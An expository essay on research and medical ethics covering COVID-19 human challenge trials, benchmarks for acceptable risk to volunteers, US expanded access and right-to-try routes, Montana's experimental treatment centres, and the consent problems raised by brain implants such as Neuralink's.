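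Critics argued that the trials probably wouldn't speed up vaccines. Steel uses an estimate that a young, healthy volunteer would have a 0.0025% risk of death, which comes to 0.0009 expected deaths among 36 volunteers. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, so preventing 2% of them would have saved 300,000 people. By Steel's arithmetic, a one in 300 million chance of doing so would have been enough to justify the trial. This makes it hard to call the study disproportionate, but almost any study of a widespread disease would pass this test as easily. Steel accepts this, so his account relies on the separate limit on risk to rule out the really dangerous studies.

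According to dates in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, the UK trial began in March 2021. Steuwer notes that other researchers had developed safe and effective vaccines by then. Killingley, Mann and colleagues describe the trial's stages in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*. The team put drops of virus into the noses of three people, then seven more, and planned to give each of the ten the antiviral drug remdesivir as soon as two consecutive swabs showed the virus. An independent safety committee reviewed the results before the team continued without that precaution.

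*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* gives the final results for 36 people aged 18 to 29 who received the virus. Two turned out to have antibodies already, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and 15 lost their sense of smell or found it distorted. Nobody had a serious adverse event. In the earlier analysis by Killingley and colleagues, five people still had a disturbed sense of smell after 180 days.

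That outcome fits the prediction that the risk would be low, but 18 infections are too few to confirm it. The best evidence that young adults would survive came from the much larger number who had caught COVID naturally.

The trial tested no vaccine, so it can't show whether the 2020 proposal would have saved lives. It measured how infection develops and found live virus in the nose until about ten days after exposure, on average. A second UK study exposed 36 people with existing immunity to doses up to 10,000 times higher, and *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* reports that none developed a sustained infection. This suggests the method works best early in a pandemic, when doctors know least about the disease.

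Judged by Savulescu's questions, the UK team estimated and reduced the risk well. The benefit was smaller than Eyal and colleagues had hoped, but so was the danger. A proposed Zika virus trial was a harder case. According to *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, an ethics panel was concerned that its social value and its risks to volunteers and other people were uncertain.

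### Kidney donors, loggers and divers

Many writers look for an upper limit on risk in activities that society already accepts. Kidney donation is a common comparison because a healthy person undergoes surgery for somebody else's benefit. *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie, 2024) reports that 36 of 164,593 US donors died within 90 days of the operation. The rate was about 3 per 10,000 until 2012 and 0.9 per 10,000 from 2013 to 2022. The recent figure is based on only five deaths, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.0 per 10,000.

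The risk of death for individual kidney donors can differ widely from the average. Over the three decades, 4.0 per 10,000 male donors died, compared with 1.0 per 10,000 female donors. Among people who donated from 2004 onwards, the rate was 7.5 per 10,000 for those with a history of high blood pressure and 1.4 for those without. The rate also depends on which deaths are counted. *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* gives a two-year death rate of 0.11% for donors between 2007 and 2011, which falls to 0.05% when deaths from cancer, accidents, homicide and suicide are excluded.

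The risk of an operation also depends on the patient's health. *One size does not fit all* compares an older figure of 3.1 deaths per 10,000 kidney donors with 260 per 10,000 among people who had a kidney removed for other reasons. Surgeons accept only healthy donors, so a researcher who recruits sick people can't assume the donors' death rate applies to them, even for similar surgery.

Kidney donation would also make a strange upper limit on risk because estimates of its risk keep changing. Segal and Wendler argue that people can consent to a kidney biopsy for research, with a risk of death between 0.0125% and 0.3%, partly because donors accept a risk of 0.03% to 0.06%. Massie's latest estimate for donation is 0.009%, which is below even the lowest biopsy estimate. If donation set the limit, a biopsy that once seemed acceptable would now be too dangerous, although its own risk hadn't changed.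 Steel argues more generally that the risk of an acceptable activity may be far below the highest acceptable risk. Cycling is acceptable, and basketball injures slightly more players each year than cycling injures cyclists, but that doesn't mean basketball should be illegal.

*Three Decades of Living Liver Donor Outcomes* (Kelly, Truby and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 of 8,619 US donors died within 90 days, or nearly 1 in 1,000, though the rate was much lower after 2006. Surgeons have therefore accepted a risk of that size for somebody else's sake. But a liver donor can expect to help a particular patient, as Miller and Joffe stress in their argument about discarded kidneys, while a research volunteer can't be sure of helping anyone. Paquette and Shah (2020), who defend a limit on research risk, add that the activities usually compared with research bring much more social esteem than joining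 a trial.

Work and sport are even looser comparisons. Logging, one of the deadliest jobs in the United States, kills roughly 1 in 1,000 full-time workers a year. A logger who stays for 20 years runs about 20 times the risk of a volunteer who accepts a single procedure with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. The logger also earns a living from the work and has some control over the danger. In a 2014 comparison with organ donation, *Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* puts mortality from scuba diving at about 0.02%. That figure is of little use to a volunteer unless it is clear whether it covers one dive, a year or a lifetime.

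Some ethicists exclude dangerous sports because people enjoy them. Steel thinks this has an absurd implication, that it could be acceptable to parachute off a cliff for fun but not to make the same jump to save someone stranded at the bottom. The wish to save a life can make a risk worth taking for the jumper, just as enjoyment can.

### The same risk for two people

Suppose two 40-year-olds want the same experimental drug, which kills 1 in 1,000 people immediately. Both are competent and well informed, and nobody else is at risk. One has a fatal disease and expects to live two more years. The drug offers this person a 10% chance of one extra year. The other is healthy, expects to live 40 more years and wants a better memory. The drug has a 5% chance of improving this person's memory and would not otherwise affect their health.

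The patient's expected loss is 2/1,000 of a year, or less than 18 hours, and the expected gain is about 36 days. The healthy person's expected loss is 40/1,000 of a year, or about 15 days, and they gain no extra time.

| View | Patient | Healthy person | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer's informed choice decides | Allow | Allow | Both have chosen freely |
| Ceiling of 1% on the total risk of death | Allow | Allow | Both face 0.1% |
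| Ceiling at kidney donors' 0.009%, on total risk | Refuse | Refuse | Both face about 11 times as much |
| Ceiling at kidney donors' 0.009%, on net risk | Allow | Refuse | Only the patient expects a health gain that offsets the risk |
| Steel's ratio | Allow | Depends | The healthy person's risk needs a larger benefit to others |

Views based only on consent, or only on the chance of dying, treat these two people the same. The other views distinguish them because the healthy person would lose 20 times as many years by dying, and because the drug might extend the patient's life. Feinberg's sliding scale falls in between, allowing both to go ahead but requiring stronger evidence that the healthy person's choice was voluntary, since that person has more to lose.

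Whether the risk is worth taking for the healthy person depends heavily on whether a better memory counts as a benefit. If it does, a 5% chance of it would make up for the lost 15 days if it improved each remaining year by more than about 2%. Many people might value it that much. A committee that counts only health will see the same choice as a pure loss. It would need a reason to prefer its own list of benefits to the volunteer's, and the size of the risk isn't one, because the patient faces exactly the same risk.

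## Unapproved drugs with and without a regulator

Since 2018, Americans with life-threatening illnesses have had two ways to ask for the same unapproved drug. Expanded access requires the agreement of the FDA and an ethics committee, while right to try requires neither. Right to try has hardly been used, for reasons that have more to do with companies than with the FDA. This suggests that the FDA's veto was not the main thing keeping dying people from experimental drugs.

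### Two requests for one drug

Suppose the woman with ALS wants a drug that has finished Phase 1 and is now in a larger trial, which won't take her because her breathing is too weak. An expanded access request has five steps:

1. Her doctor confirms that she meets the medical conditions.
2. The doctor asks the company for the drug. If the company refuses, the FDA can't overrule it.
3. The doctor sends the FDA a request, and FDA staff review it.
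4. An ethics committee reviews the treatment plan and the consent document.
5. She gives her consent, and the doctor starts treatment. Safety reports go to the FDA.

The paperwork used to be a serious complaint, but FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* reports that the simplified form now takes 45 minutes to complete. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests immediately by phone and took a median of four days for the rest. According to Bodie, the company may charge the patient for the direct costs of supplying the drug, but not for development costs or profit.

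Under right to try, the doctor certifies that the patient is eligible, and the company may not pay the doctor directly for doing so. The patient signs a consent form, and if the company agrees, it sends the drug. Afterwards the company has to include the drug in a yearly summary to the FDA.

Right to try therefore removes steps 3 and 4 and leaves step 2 unchanged. The patient loses the protection of FDA staff, who can refuse a treatment plan or change it before approving it. The bioethicist Alison Bateman-House told FactCheck.org that FDA staff draw on confidential results from trials and from other patients who got the drug through expanded access. If a trial elsewhere has just found liver damage at the dose the doctor proposes, the FDA may know before the doctor. The company would know too, but under right to try the patient depends on the company to disclose it.

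### The Abigail Alliance case

The campaign for access to unapproved drugs without the FDA goes back to Abigail Burroughs, a student with terminal head and neck cancer. As Mahant (2020) recounts in *"Right-to-Try" experimental drugs*, her oncologist recommended Erbitux, which researchers were then testing against colorectal cancer, but she wasn't eligible for the trials. She died in 2001. Her father, Frank Burroughs, founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003, claiming that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to obtain drugs that have passed Phase 1.

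The case became known as *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, after the head of the FDA. In 2006 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Alliance, two to one. The full court reversed the decision in 2007, eight to two. American courts protect a right not listed in the Constitution only if it is deeply rooted in the nation's history, and the majority instead found a long history of drug regulation. The dissenters thought the majority had described the right too narrowly, since the law has long let people act to save their own lives. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2008.

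The ruling settled what the Constitution requires. Someone who believes in a moral right to self-medicate could accept the majority's entire historical account and still want Congress to change the law. The majority thought elected politicians should settle the matter.

Campaigners took up that invitation. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, wrote a model bill, and 33 states had passed right-to-try laws based on it by January 2017. Publicity about individual patients helped. In March 2014, millions of Americans heard about Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with cancer whose infection after a bone marrow transplant could not be treated with antibiotics. His doctors wanted an experimental antiviral drug. The FDA had the authority to allow it, but the company, Chimerix, declined to supply it and changed its mind only after the story spread. A right-to-try law would not have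 overridden the company's refusal in this case, one of the best known of the period.

Bodie distinguishes between two aims behind the laws, which were to get drugs to dying people faster and, for the Goldwater Institute, to take the government out of a personal decision. Someone with the second aim might consider the 2018 Act a success even if no patient ever used it. But most of the politicians who promoted it promised access, which can be measured.

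### The FDA's refusals

In fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests (99.1%) to treat a single patient through expanded access. It refused at most 158, or about 32 a year. The true number may be lower, since a request would also count as not approved if the doctor withdrew it or the patient died. The approval rate was also 99.1% from 2010 to 2015, when the FDA approved 7,110 of 7,176 requests.

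Right to try therefore can't have spared many patients a refusal. But the approval rate covers only the requests that reached the FDA, and the FDA's power to refuse can also limit access by causing delays or discouraging people from applying.

A four-day delay is long for someone who may die this week, which is why the FDA decides emergencies by phone. For most other patients, it is short compared with the weeks that a company or hospital may take to decide.

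Deterrence is harder to measure because requests that were never made leave no record. Some doctors may not have started a request because they expected a refusal or didn't have the time. A company may have turned patients away because it thought the FDA would refuse them. A 99% approval rate could occur because the FDA had almost no objections, or because its objections were so predictable that people submitted only acceptable requests.

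The 2018 Act provides a rough test of this. If fear of the FDA had been holding back many doctors and companies, they should have started offering unapproved drugs once they no longer needed its permission.

The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs that companies supplied under the Act from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. The total of 21 may include some drugs more than once if a company supplied them in more than one period. As of February 2026, the summary had no figures for 2025. The FDA doesn't publish the number of patients, and the Goldwater Institute told FactCheck.org that privacy laws prevent the institute from tracking them. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House offered no evidence, and Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only "a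 handful of reported cases".

Doctors' own accounts support this. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% (about 109) had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14% (about 33) through right to try. The survey counted attempts, so it doesn't show how many patients received a drug. Still, enough doctors had attempted the right-to-try route that the law's poor record can't be due to nobody having heard of it.

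The test is rough because the FDA kept its power over what companies want most, approval to sell the drug. A company that no longer needs permission to treat one patient may still worry about annoying the agency or giving it bad results. Singer, who supported the Act and now calls it a right that exists mostly on paper, makes this point. The record shows that abolishing one permission did very little, but not how companies would behave if the FDA had no say over the market, which is the change Singer and Flanigan want.

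### Why companies say no

Lurie told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the FDA to refuse requests. He gave no count of their refusals, and there's no published total to compare with the FDA's 158. Singer, who is on the other side of the debate, agrees with him. According to Singer, a man with ALS whose name is in the Act's title still couldn't get treatment in 2019 because companies declined to provide it.

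Bodie's list of the reasons companies gave before 2018 makes it fairly easy to see why the Act didn't persuade them:

| Reason for refusing | What the 2018 Act did about it |
|---|---|
| The company has made only a little of the drug | Nothing |
| It has too few staff or facilities to handle requests | Nothing |
| Patients might sue | Freed the company from liability |
| Bad outcomes might count against the drug | Limited how the FDA may use the results |

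The FDA only has to decide whether this drug is reasonable for this patient, but the company also has to consider its trial. If it has made enough of the drug for 120 participants, each dose it gives to someone outside the trial may slow the trial and delay finding out whether the drug works. A small company may also have no staff to spare for reviewing the medical records of patients who request the drug. Refusing a dying person for these reasons can be right, and it isn't paternalistic, because the company isn't claiming to know what is good for the patient.

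Companies' fear of bad outcomes seems exaggerated. The FDA counted more than 10,000 expanded access requests in the ten years to 2014, and only two cases in which an adverse event during that access led it to put a drug's development on hold. But a company whose whole value rests on one drug may not find that very reassuring.

Large companies also have reasons to prefer providing unapproved drugs under FDA oversight. Bateman-House points out that a company seeking FDA approval for a drug gains little by bypassing the agency when it gives the drug to patients. Johnson & Johnson's policy requires FDA oversight because the agency may be the only body that has all the relevant safety data, and Pfizer has also said it supports FDA oversight. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes right to try because, in its view, the laws remove important protections without improving access.

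The Act may have helped patients indirectly. Bateman-House, a critic, and Singer, a supporter, both think the publicity taught people that expanded access existed, and Singer adds that it pushed the FDA to simplify its form. Consistent with their view, single-patient requests to the FDA rose from about 1,200 a year from 2010 to 2015 to about 3,600 a year from 2019 to 2023. But the later period includes the COVID pandemic, when many hospitals were asking for experimental treatments, so the Act can't account for the whole increase.

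### What happened to the patients

Thousands of people have taken unapproved drugs through expanded access, but it is mostly impossible to say how they fared. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* (Miller, Ross and colleagues, 2017) found 398 programmes on the US government's trial registry, of which eight (2%) had posted any results.

The expanded access programmes supplied 210 drugs, and the FDA later approved 160 of them, or 76%. Only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 are approved, so on this measure patients in these programmes were getting unusually good drugs. It doesn't follow that expanded access helps a drug win approval.

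The likelier explanation is timing. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (Puthumana, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examined 92 approved drugs that had an expanded access programme before approval. The median programme opened 10 months before approval, after more than five years of development. For 64 of the 92 drugs, it opened within six months before or after the company applied to the FDA. By then the main trials were usually over or nearly over. The companies had enough data to think the drug worked, and no longer needed the same patients for a study.

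The approval rate also depends on which requests are counted. According to Puthumana and colleagues, a 2017 study that Lurie co-wrote found that the FDA approves fewer than half of such medicines. Companies tend to register programmes for groups of patients when a drug is close to approval, while a doctor with one desperate patient may request any drug. That would explain much of the gap, though the registry was also incomplete.

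These studies don't fully support either side. Puthumana and colleagues conclude that the FDA and the industry have struck a good balance between access and safety. That may not be true for patients who died before a programme opened. The 99% approval rate doesn't cover them, because their doctors had no programme to apply to and perhaps no company willing to make an exception. Programmes also weren't clearly opening any earlier. The median programme opened 13 months before approval among drugs approved before 2011, and 8 months before approval among those approved after 2014. Companies are probably more responsible for this than the FDA, since they decide when to open a programme.

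Right to try was meant to cover drugs at an earlier stage, as soon as they had finished Phase 1. Nobody has published outcomes for the patients who used it. All 21 entries in the FDA's table are for drugs whose outcome data played no part in a review. The closest available guide to how patients fare on such early drugs is the results of Phase 1 trials. Mahant cites a review of 460 Phase 1 cancer trials from 1991 to 2002, with 11,935 participants. Tumours responded, meaning they shrank, in 10.6% of the patients assessed for response, and 0.49% of participants, or about 58 people, died of toxic effects. In trials of a single new chemotherapy drug, the response rate was 4.4%. A smaller tumour doesn't always mean a longer life. These figures may understate the benefits, because cancer drugs have improved since 2002. They may also understate the harms, because trial participants are healthier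 and better monitored than most people who ask for a drug outside a trial.

### What uncontrolled data cannot show

Better reporting would help, but even complete records of these patients wouldn't answer the main question, because expanded access patients aren't randomly assigned to treatment and there's no comparable group that went without the drug.

Comparing people who took an experimental drug with all patients who have the disease can make a useless drug look effective, because people have to live long enough to get it. In a hypothetical example, a disease kills 25 of every 100 patients in the first six months after diagnosis and another 25 in the next six, and getting the drug takes six months. If the 75 patients still alive at six months all receive the drug and it does nothing, 50 of them will live to one year after diagnosis. Their survival rate is 67%, compared with 50% among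 all patients.

Other biases also make the drugs look better than they are. Patients who find a willing company often have persistent families, good doctors and money, each of which can lengthen a life. But people who have run out of options are sicker than trial participants, which makes the drugs look worse. When such a patient has a stroke, it's hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused it. Nobody can correct for the overall error without knowing its direction.

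Uncontrolled data can still be convincing when the effect is huge and the disease is predictable. If ten patients with an invariably fatal infection recover within a week, no control group is needed. Uncontrolled data can also reveal a serious harm that the trials missed. But most experimental drugs that work have modest effects, which are easy to confuse with chance.

A gene therapy for Huntington's disease falls somewhere in between. *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (Singer, Reason, 2026) describes AMT-130, which surgeons inject deep into the brain through small holes in the skull. Huntington's is an inherited, fatal disease that destroys brain cells, and no approved treatment slows it. In September 2025 the Dutch company uniQure reported that, over three years, the disease had progressed about 75% more slowly in patients who received the higher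 dose than in matched patients from a database. The FDA had earlier agreed that this kind of comparison could support an application for approval, but it backed away from that position in November 2025.

Singer thinks informed patients and their doctors should decide without waiting for the FDA. A 75% difference is large, and a patient who loses more function every year has a strong reason not to wait. But people who volunteer for brain surgery and pass a trial's screening may differ from people in a database in ways that matching misses, and nobody can remove the treatment afterward. A well-informed patient could reasonably take the treatment now or wait, which supports Singer's view that the patient should choose.

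The FDA's verdict may not be what stops patients from getting AMT-130. Either existing route could deliver it to a patient who qualifies, if uniQure and a surgical team were willing. The obstacle would probably be money. A company that can recover only its direct costs has little reason to organise neurosurgery for large numbers of people. Critics of right to try, as summarised by Mahant, point out that insurers don't pay for it and may deny hospice care to patients who use it. Unlike approval, a right to be left alone would not change who pays.

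### Montana sells to anyone who consents

Montana has addressed the money problem directly. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, from the pro-longevity site Lifespan.io, traces how the law changed. The state passed an ordinary right-to-try law for terminally ill people in 2015 and dropped the terminal illness requirement in 2023. In 2025 a narrow majority passed SB 535, which created a new kind of licensed clinic, the experimental treatment centre, that can charge for unapproved treatments. The final rules took effect on 25 July 2026.

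The Montana Code Annotated's *Patient Requirements* (2025) requires a patient to have evaluated the approved treatments, received a recommendation and supporting paperwork from a health care provider, and given informed consent. The patient doesn't have to be ill, so a healthy 40-year-old who wants a better memory can ask on the same terms as someone with a year to live. The final rules for the centres, in the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), also require the patient's file to document that the patient has tried approved treatments, though it's hard to see how that would apply to someone who isn't ill. Some of the eligible drugs will have been tested in as few as 10 healthy people, according to Hamzelou's *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (2026). The company sets the price. Kyle Faget, a lawyer quoted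 in McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana's post-Phase I drug access law* (2026), sees this as the critical break with the federal routes, which limit companies to recovering their direct costs.

The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services still requires each centre to have a review board of at least five people, including a Montana doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who knows clinical outcome data. No member may have a financial or other interest in the centre. Before a centre offers a treatment, the board must document that its safety standards match those of recognised regulators, that patients can understand the consent procedure, and that the balance of risk and benefit is reasonable. Centres must report serious adverse events to the state within five days. Each year the board must publish how many treatments it approved, how many serious adverse events occurred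 and how patients fared.

On paper, Montana's rules provide much more oversight than the federal Act, and more public data than either federal route has produced. But they don't require evidence that a treatment works. Companies pay $12,500 for each review, so a board known for refusing may run short of applicants. Commercial ethics committees in ordinary research are in a similar position. *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, questions how consistent and rigorous the boards would be, because centres can share them and contract for them independently. Patients must also sign an agreement containing the full text of the state's provision on immunity from lawsuits, so the immunity is at least disclosed to them.

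The first board includes three well-known researchers on ageing, a Montana oncologist and Jessica Flanigan, the philosopher who would let the FDA certify drugs but not keep them off the market. Her board can keep a drug out of Montana's centres, though she may think a local veto is better than a federal one. Infinita, which set up the board, belongs to the movement that campaigned for the law. Its founder, Niklas Anzinger, runs an investment firm and a residential community in Honduras that houses a gene therapy clinic. By September 2026 the first drug had won approval, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), and Anzinger expected ten or more submissions over the following year. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026.

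Supporters say people already fly abroad for these treatments. Matt Kaeberlein, a researcher on the board, describes Montana as a middle way between the present system and unregulated clinics. For someone who would otherwise have gone to Honduras, a licensed clinic with a nearby hospital and a duty to report harms is very likely an improvement. But a state-licensed clinic will also attract people who would never have made the trip, and they will get an unproven treatment instead of none.

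How bad that swap is depends on the drugs. By the FDA's figures for Phases 2 and 3, only eight to ten of every hundred drugs that qualify for sale in Montana would go on to pass both. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that ethicists object to the law on these grounds, and the law's supporters use the same 10% figure. A dying person might accept those odds. A healthy customer who hopes to live longer faces the same odds with much more to lose, and proof would take decades to arrive. Science-Based Medicine, a site that criticises unproven treatments, complains that coverage keeps presenting the law as help for the desperate, when the law doesn't require customers to be desperate.

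Nobody yet knows whether Montana's law will survive a legal challenge. Approval by a Montana board does not count under federal law, which generally bars companies from selling unapproved drugs. Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026) lists open questions, including whether federal law overrides the state's rules, whether the FDA will enforce federal law, and whether taking part would complicate a company's later application for FDA approval. Companies with the most to lose will probably wait, so the first to take part may not have the best drugs.

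Other states have loosened their laws less. Utah, Texas and Florida allow some unapproved stem cell treatments. New Hampshire's governor signed a 2026 bill on severe illness under the state's right-to-try act (New Hampshire General Court, 2026).

### Does early access starve trials or feed them?

A patient who joins a randomised trial may get a placebo, so if she can buy the drug from a clinic, she has a good reason not to join. If enough patients stay out, nobody finds out whether the drug works. Both federal routes guard against this by excluding anyone who can join a trial of the drug. Montana's patient requirements include no such exclusion.

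Pharmaceutical Executive's *Right–to-Try Does Not Undermine Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that state programmes will support trials. Its best point is about the patients trials turn away. When researchers applied the entry criteria of 38 ALS trials to 2,904 patients, about 60% were ineligible on the day of diagnosis. Sarah Nauser, a former police officer with ALS, had 42% of normal breathing capacity when trials typically required at least 65%, and her symptoms had begun three years before her diagnosis when most trials allowed no more than two. Treating her takes nobody away from a study. That is a strong argument for giving excluded patients access, and also for the federal rule that Montana left out.

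The article also claims that most trials fail for lack of patients or money, so income and data from early access could rescue good drugs. It relies on an analysis of 905 trials that stopped early, 68% of them for reasons unrelated to their data and 21% because of poor efficacy or toxicity. That count excludes trials that ran to the end and found that the drug didn't work, so it is much less useful for explaining why drugs fail than why trials are abandoned.

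Some promising drugs do run out of money, as Goodwin also notes, and sales in Montana might keep a small company alive. The article predicts that a company whose drug disappoints in early use will give up sooner, saving everyone time. But uncontrolled data rarely show failure that clearly, and a company with paying customers has a reason not to look too closely. If it can sell a drug for years without finishing its trials, it may decide that finishing them is riskier than not.

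The legal argument is also awkward because the article treats state programmes as medical practice, which needs no ethics committee, yet asks the FDA to accept their results as evidence about the drug. If the programmes are partly meant to find out whether drugs work, their patients are in something close to research, and the worry about people mistaking research for treatment applies to them too. Montana's boards partly address this problem because they have to review consent and publish outcomes.

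*Montana's SB535 and a Potential Biotech Renaissance in America* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the case in terms of competition. It credits deregulation for the rise in China's share of new commercial trials from 8% in 2013 to 30% in 2024, against 35% for the United States. But China's reforms made it faster and easier to start a trial. The post's other example, a zone on the island of Hainan, lets hospitals use products that regulators in the US, Europe or Japan have approved. Both reforms are compatible with requiring proof before sale, so they provide little evidence about selling drugs after Phase 1.

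No one has measured the effect on enrolment, since Montana's system is only months old. The effect will depend heavily on how many people have the disease. A trial for high blood pressure could lose thousands of people to clinics and still enrol enough. If only 300 people in the country qualify for a trial that needs 150, it fails once more than half of them decide to buy the drug. Expanded access mostly avoided the problem because companies opened their programmes when enrolment was finished. A rule that closed Montana's centres to people who qualify for an open trial of the same drug would protect small trials with little harm to patients like Nauser.

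### Drugs made for a single patient

Scientists can now design a treatment for one person's mutation, and there may be nobody else to test it on. On 8 June 2026, Senator Ron Johnson introduced a bill to cover these treatments. His office's *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026) argues that the 2018 Act excludes them because it requires a completed Phase 1 trial, which a one-patient therapy can't undergo. It adds that these therapies may have no commercial route to approval. According to the Office of Rep. Biggs, 17 states have already passed laws of this kind.

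The U.S. Senate's *Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026) would cover drugs based on a patient's own genetic profile. Patients with severely debilitating illnesses would be eligible, as well as those with life-threatening ones. The manufacturer could still refuse to provide the drug, and treatment would have to take place in a facility that has promised the federal government to protect research subjects.

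The bill's supporters describe more protection than its text provides. The Office of Rep. Harshbarger's *The Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* presents the bill as a route for patients who have no approved treatments left, with oversight by an ethics committee. The text requires only that the patient has "considered" approved treatments, and it doesn't require an ethics committee to review the treatment. A facility that has made the federal promise will normally have a committee, but the bill doesn't specify whether the committee must review a plan that the hospital regards as treatment. Both gaps would be easy to close by amending the bill.

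A new route may also be unnecessary. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing drug made only for him, under a single-patient expanded access request that the FDA approved within a week. In February 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on approving such therapies when there is a plausible biological mechanism. Harshbarger's office replies that an agency can withdraw its guidance at any time, whereas patients can rely on a statute. That is a fair reason to write a route into law, but it doesn't justify leaving the FDA out.

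Outside review does the most good when nobody has taken the drug before. The patient can't learn from earlier patients, and the scientists who designed the drug are likely to be the most optimistic about it. An FDA reviewer who has seen a dozen similar molecules may be the only person in the process who knows what tends to go wrong with them.

The Senate bill went to the health committee the day Johnson introduced it (LegiScan, *US SB4698*, 2026), and a matching House bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

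## Brain implants: consent that is hard to take back

US federal rules give participants in drug and brain implant trials the same right to leave at any time, and about three-quarters of trial participants know they have it. In most cases, an experimental drug soon leaves the body after a person stops taking it. But someone who regrets getting a brain implant and leaves the study still has the device unless they have another operation to remove it.

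### Why an implant is hard to give up

A Neuralink participant can stop attending research sessions at any time. He can also stop charging the implant, which shuts it off, but its threads stay in his brain until a surgeon removes them.

Saver and Saver (2026), a law professor and a neurologist, warn in *Neural Implants* that taking an implant out can be more dangerous than putting it in. Implantation can cause a stroke, an infection or bleeding inside the skull. By the time of removal, the device may have become embedded in delicate tissue or provoked an immune reaction. Removal can also cause or worsen changes in the brain that have dangerous psychiatric effects.

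A volunteer who wants a brain implant that can be safely removed may have to accept one that is more likely to fail. The FDA rejected Neuralink's application for a human trial in 2022, and one reported concern was whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging the brain (RTTNews, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Gets FDA Approval For Human Trials*). *Musk's Neuralink has faced issues with its tiny wires for years* (Levy, 2024) reports that the company has tried to design threads that come out smoothly, so that users can later get a newer model. Anchoring the threads would help keep them in place, but could damage tissue if they came loose or a surgeon had to remove them.

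The other obstacle is that people come to rely on the device. Someone who has spent a year controlling a computer by thought loses that ability when the implant comes out, even if the surgery goes well. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, Douglas Weber, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this kind of disappointment one of the biggest risks of the research and compares it to going through a spinal cord injury a second time. Before the operation, volunteers can't easily judge how much they would mind losing an ability they have never had.

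Researchers can deal with some of this in advance. US rules require them to describe what happens if a participant withdraws. For an implant, that should include how surgeons would remove the device, how often it has been removed before and with what results, and who would pay.

### The first Neuralink participant

Noland Arbaugh has been paralysed from the shoulders down since an accident in 2016. He told Kantrowitz (2024), in *Full Q&A*, that a drunk friend called him one morning to ask if he wanted a chip in his brain, and that he agreed during the call. The selection process then took months. He went through interviews, calls with surgeons and psychiatrists, consent forms, and eight hours of scans and psychiatric and memory tests. A month later Neuralink told him it had selected him, and after another month it told him he would be the first participant. The company was mainly checking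 whether he suited the trial, but the process also gave him time to change his mind.

Arbaugh told Kantrowitz that he went first because he liked the idea of being first at something, and because he would never have forgiven himself if he had declined and the next person had been hurt. In Vance's *The Merge*, he adds that his only worry was how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong. Vance points out that the first implant would by definition be the worst one the company ever made. Arbaugh's reasons for going first would still apply even if the device did nothing for him. His trust that Musk wouldn't put the device in a human "until it's ready" was less well founded, because companies run first-in-human studies precisely because they don't yet know whether a device is ready.

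Surgeons implanted the device on 28 January 2024, and within a week he could move a cursor. About a month after the operation, he began to lose control of it. He suspected a software bug, but Neuralink's team told him the fault was in the hardware. By his account, their analysis showed that 85% of the threads, or about 54 of the 64, had retracted. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports his statement that his brain had shifted up to three times as much as the company expected, and that the company wanted to avoid further surgery.

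Engineers instead changed the algorithm to make better use of the electrodes that still worked. This restored much of what he had lost, although for a time he could not click and had to select things on the screen by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds. Before the fix, he thought it was "all going to come crashing down". Afterwards he told Scientific American that the whole point of the study was to find out "what does and doesn't work". The company planned to insert the next participant's threads 8 millimetres deep, compared with 3 to 5 millimetres in his case.

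Three people familiar with the matter told Levy that Neuralink already knew from animal tests that the threads might retract, and had judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. One of them said the FDA had seen the results. Neuralink didn't respond to Levy's questions. If the sources are right, Arbaugh's consent form should have included the risk, because a small chance that most of the device will stop working a month after brain surgery easily meets Millum and Bromwich's test for what researchers must disclose. Arbaugh accepted that risk if Neuralink told him about it, but his later good humour can't make up for the omission if it didn't.

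### What the trials have measured

Neuralink has since implanted its device in more than 30 people. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company's next trial, LINK, is for people with ALS. Silverman notes that the company hasn't announced how many people will take part, how long the trial will last or the full entry criteria. *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, reports that surgeons in London operated on seven people between October and December 2025. The announcement includes the investigators' hopes for the technology and their thanks to the patients, but no safety results.

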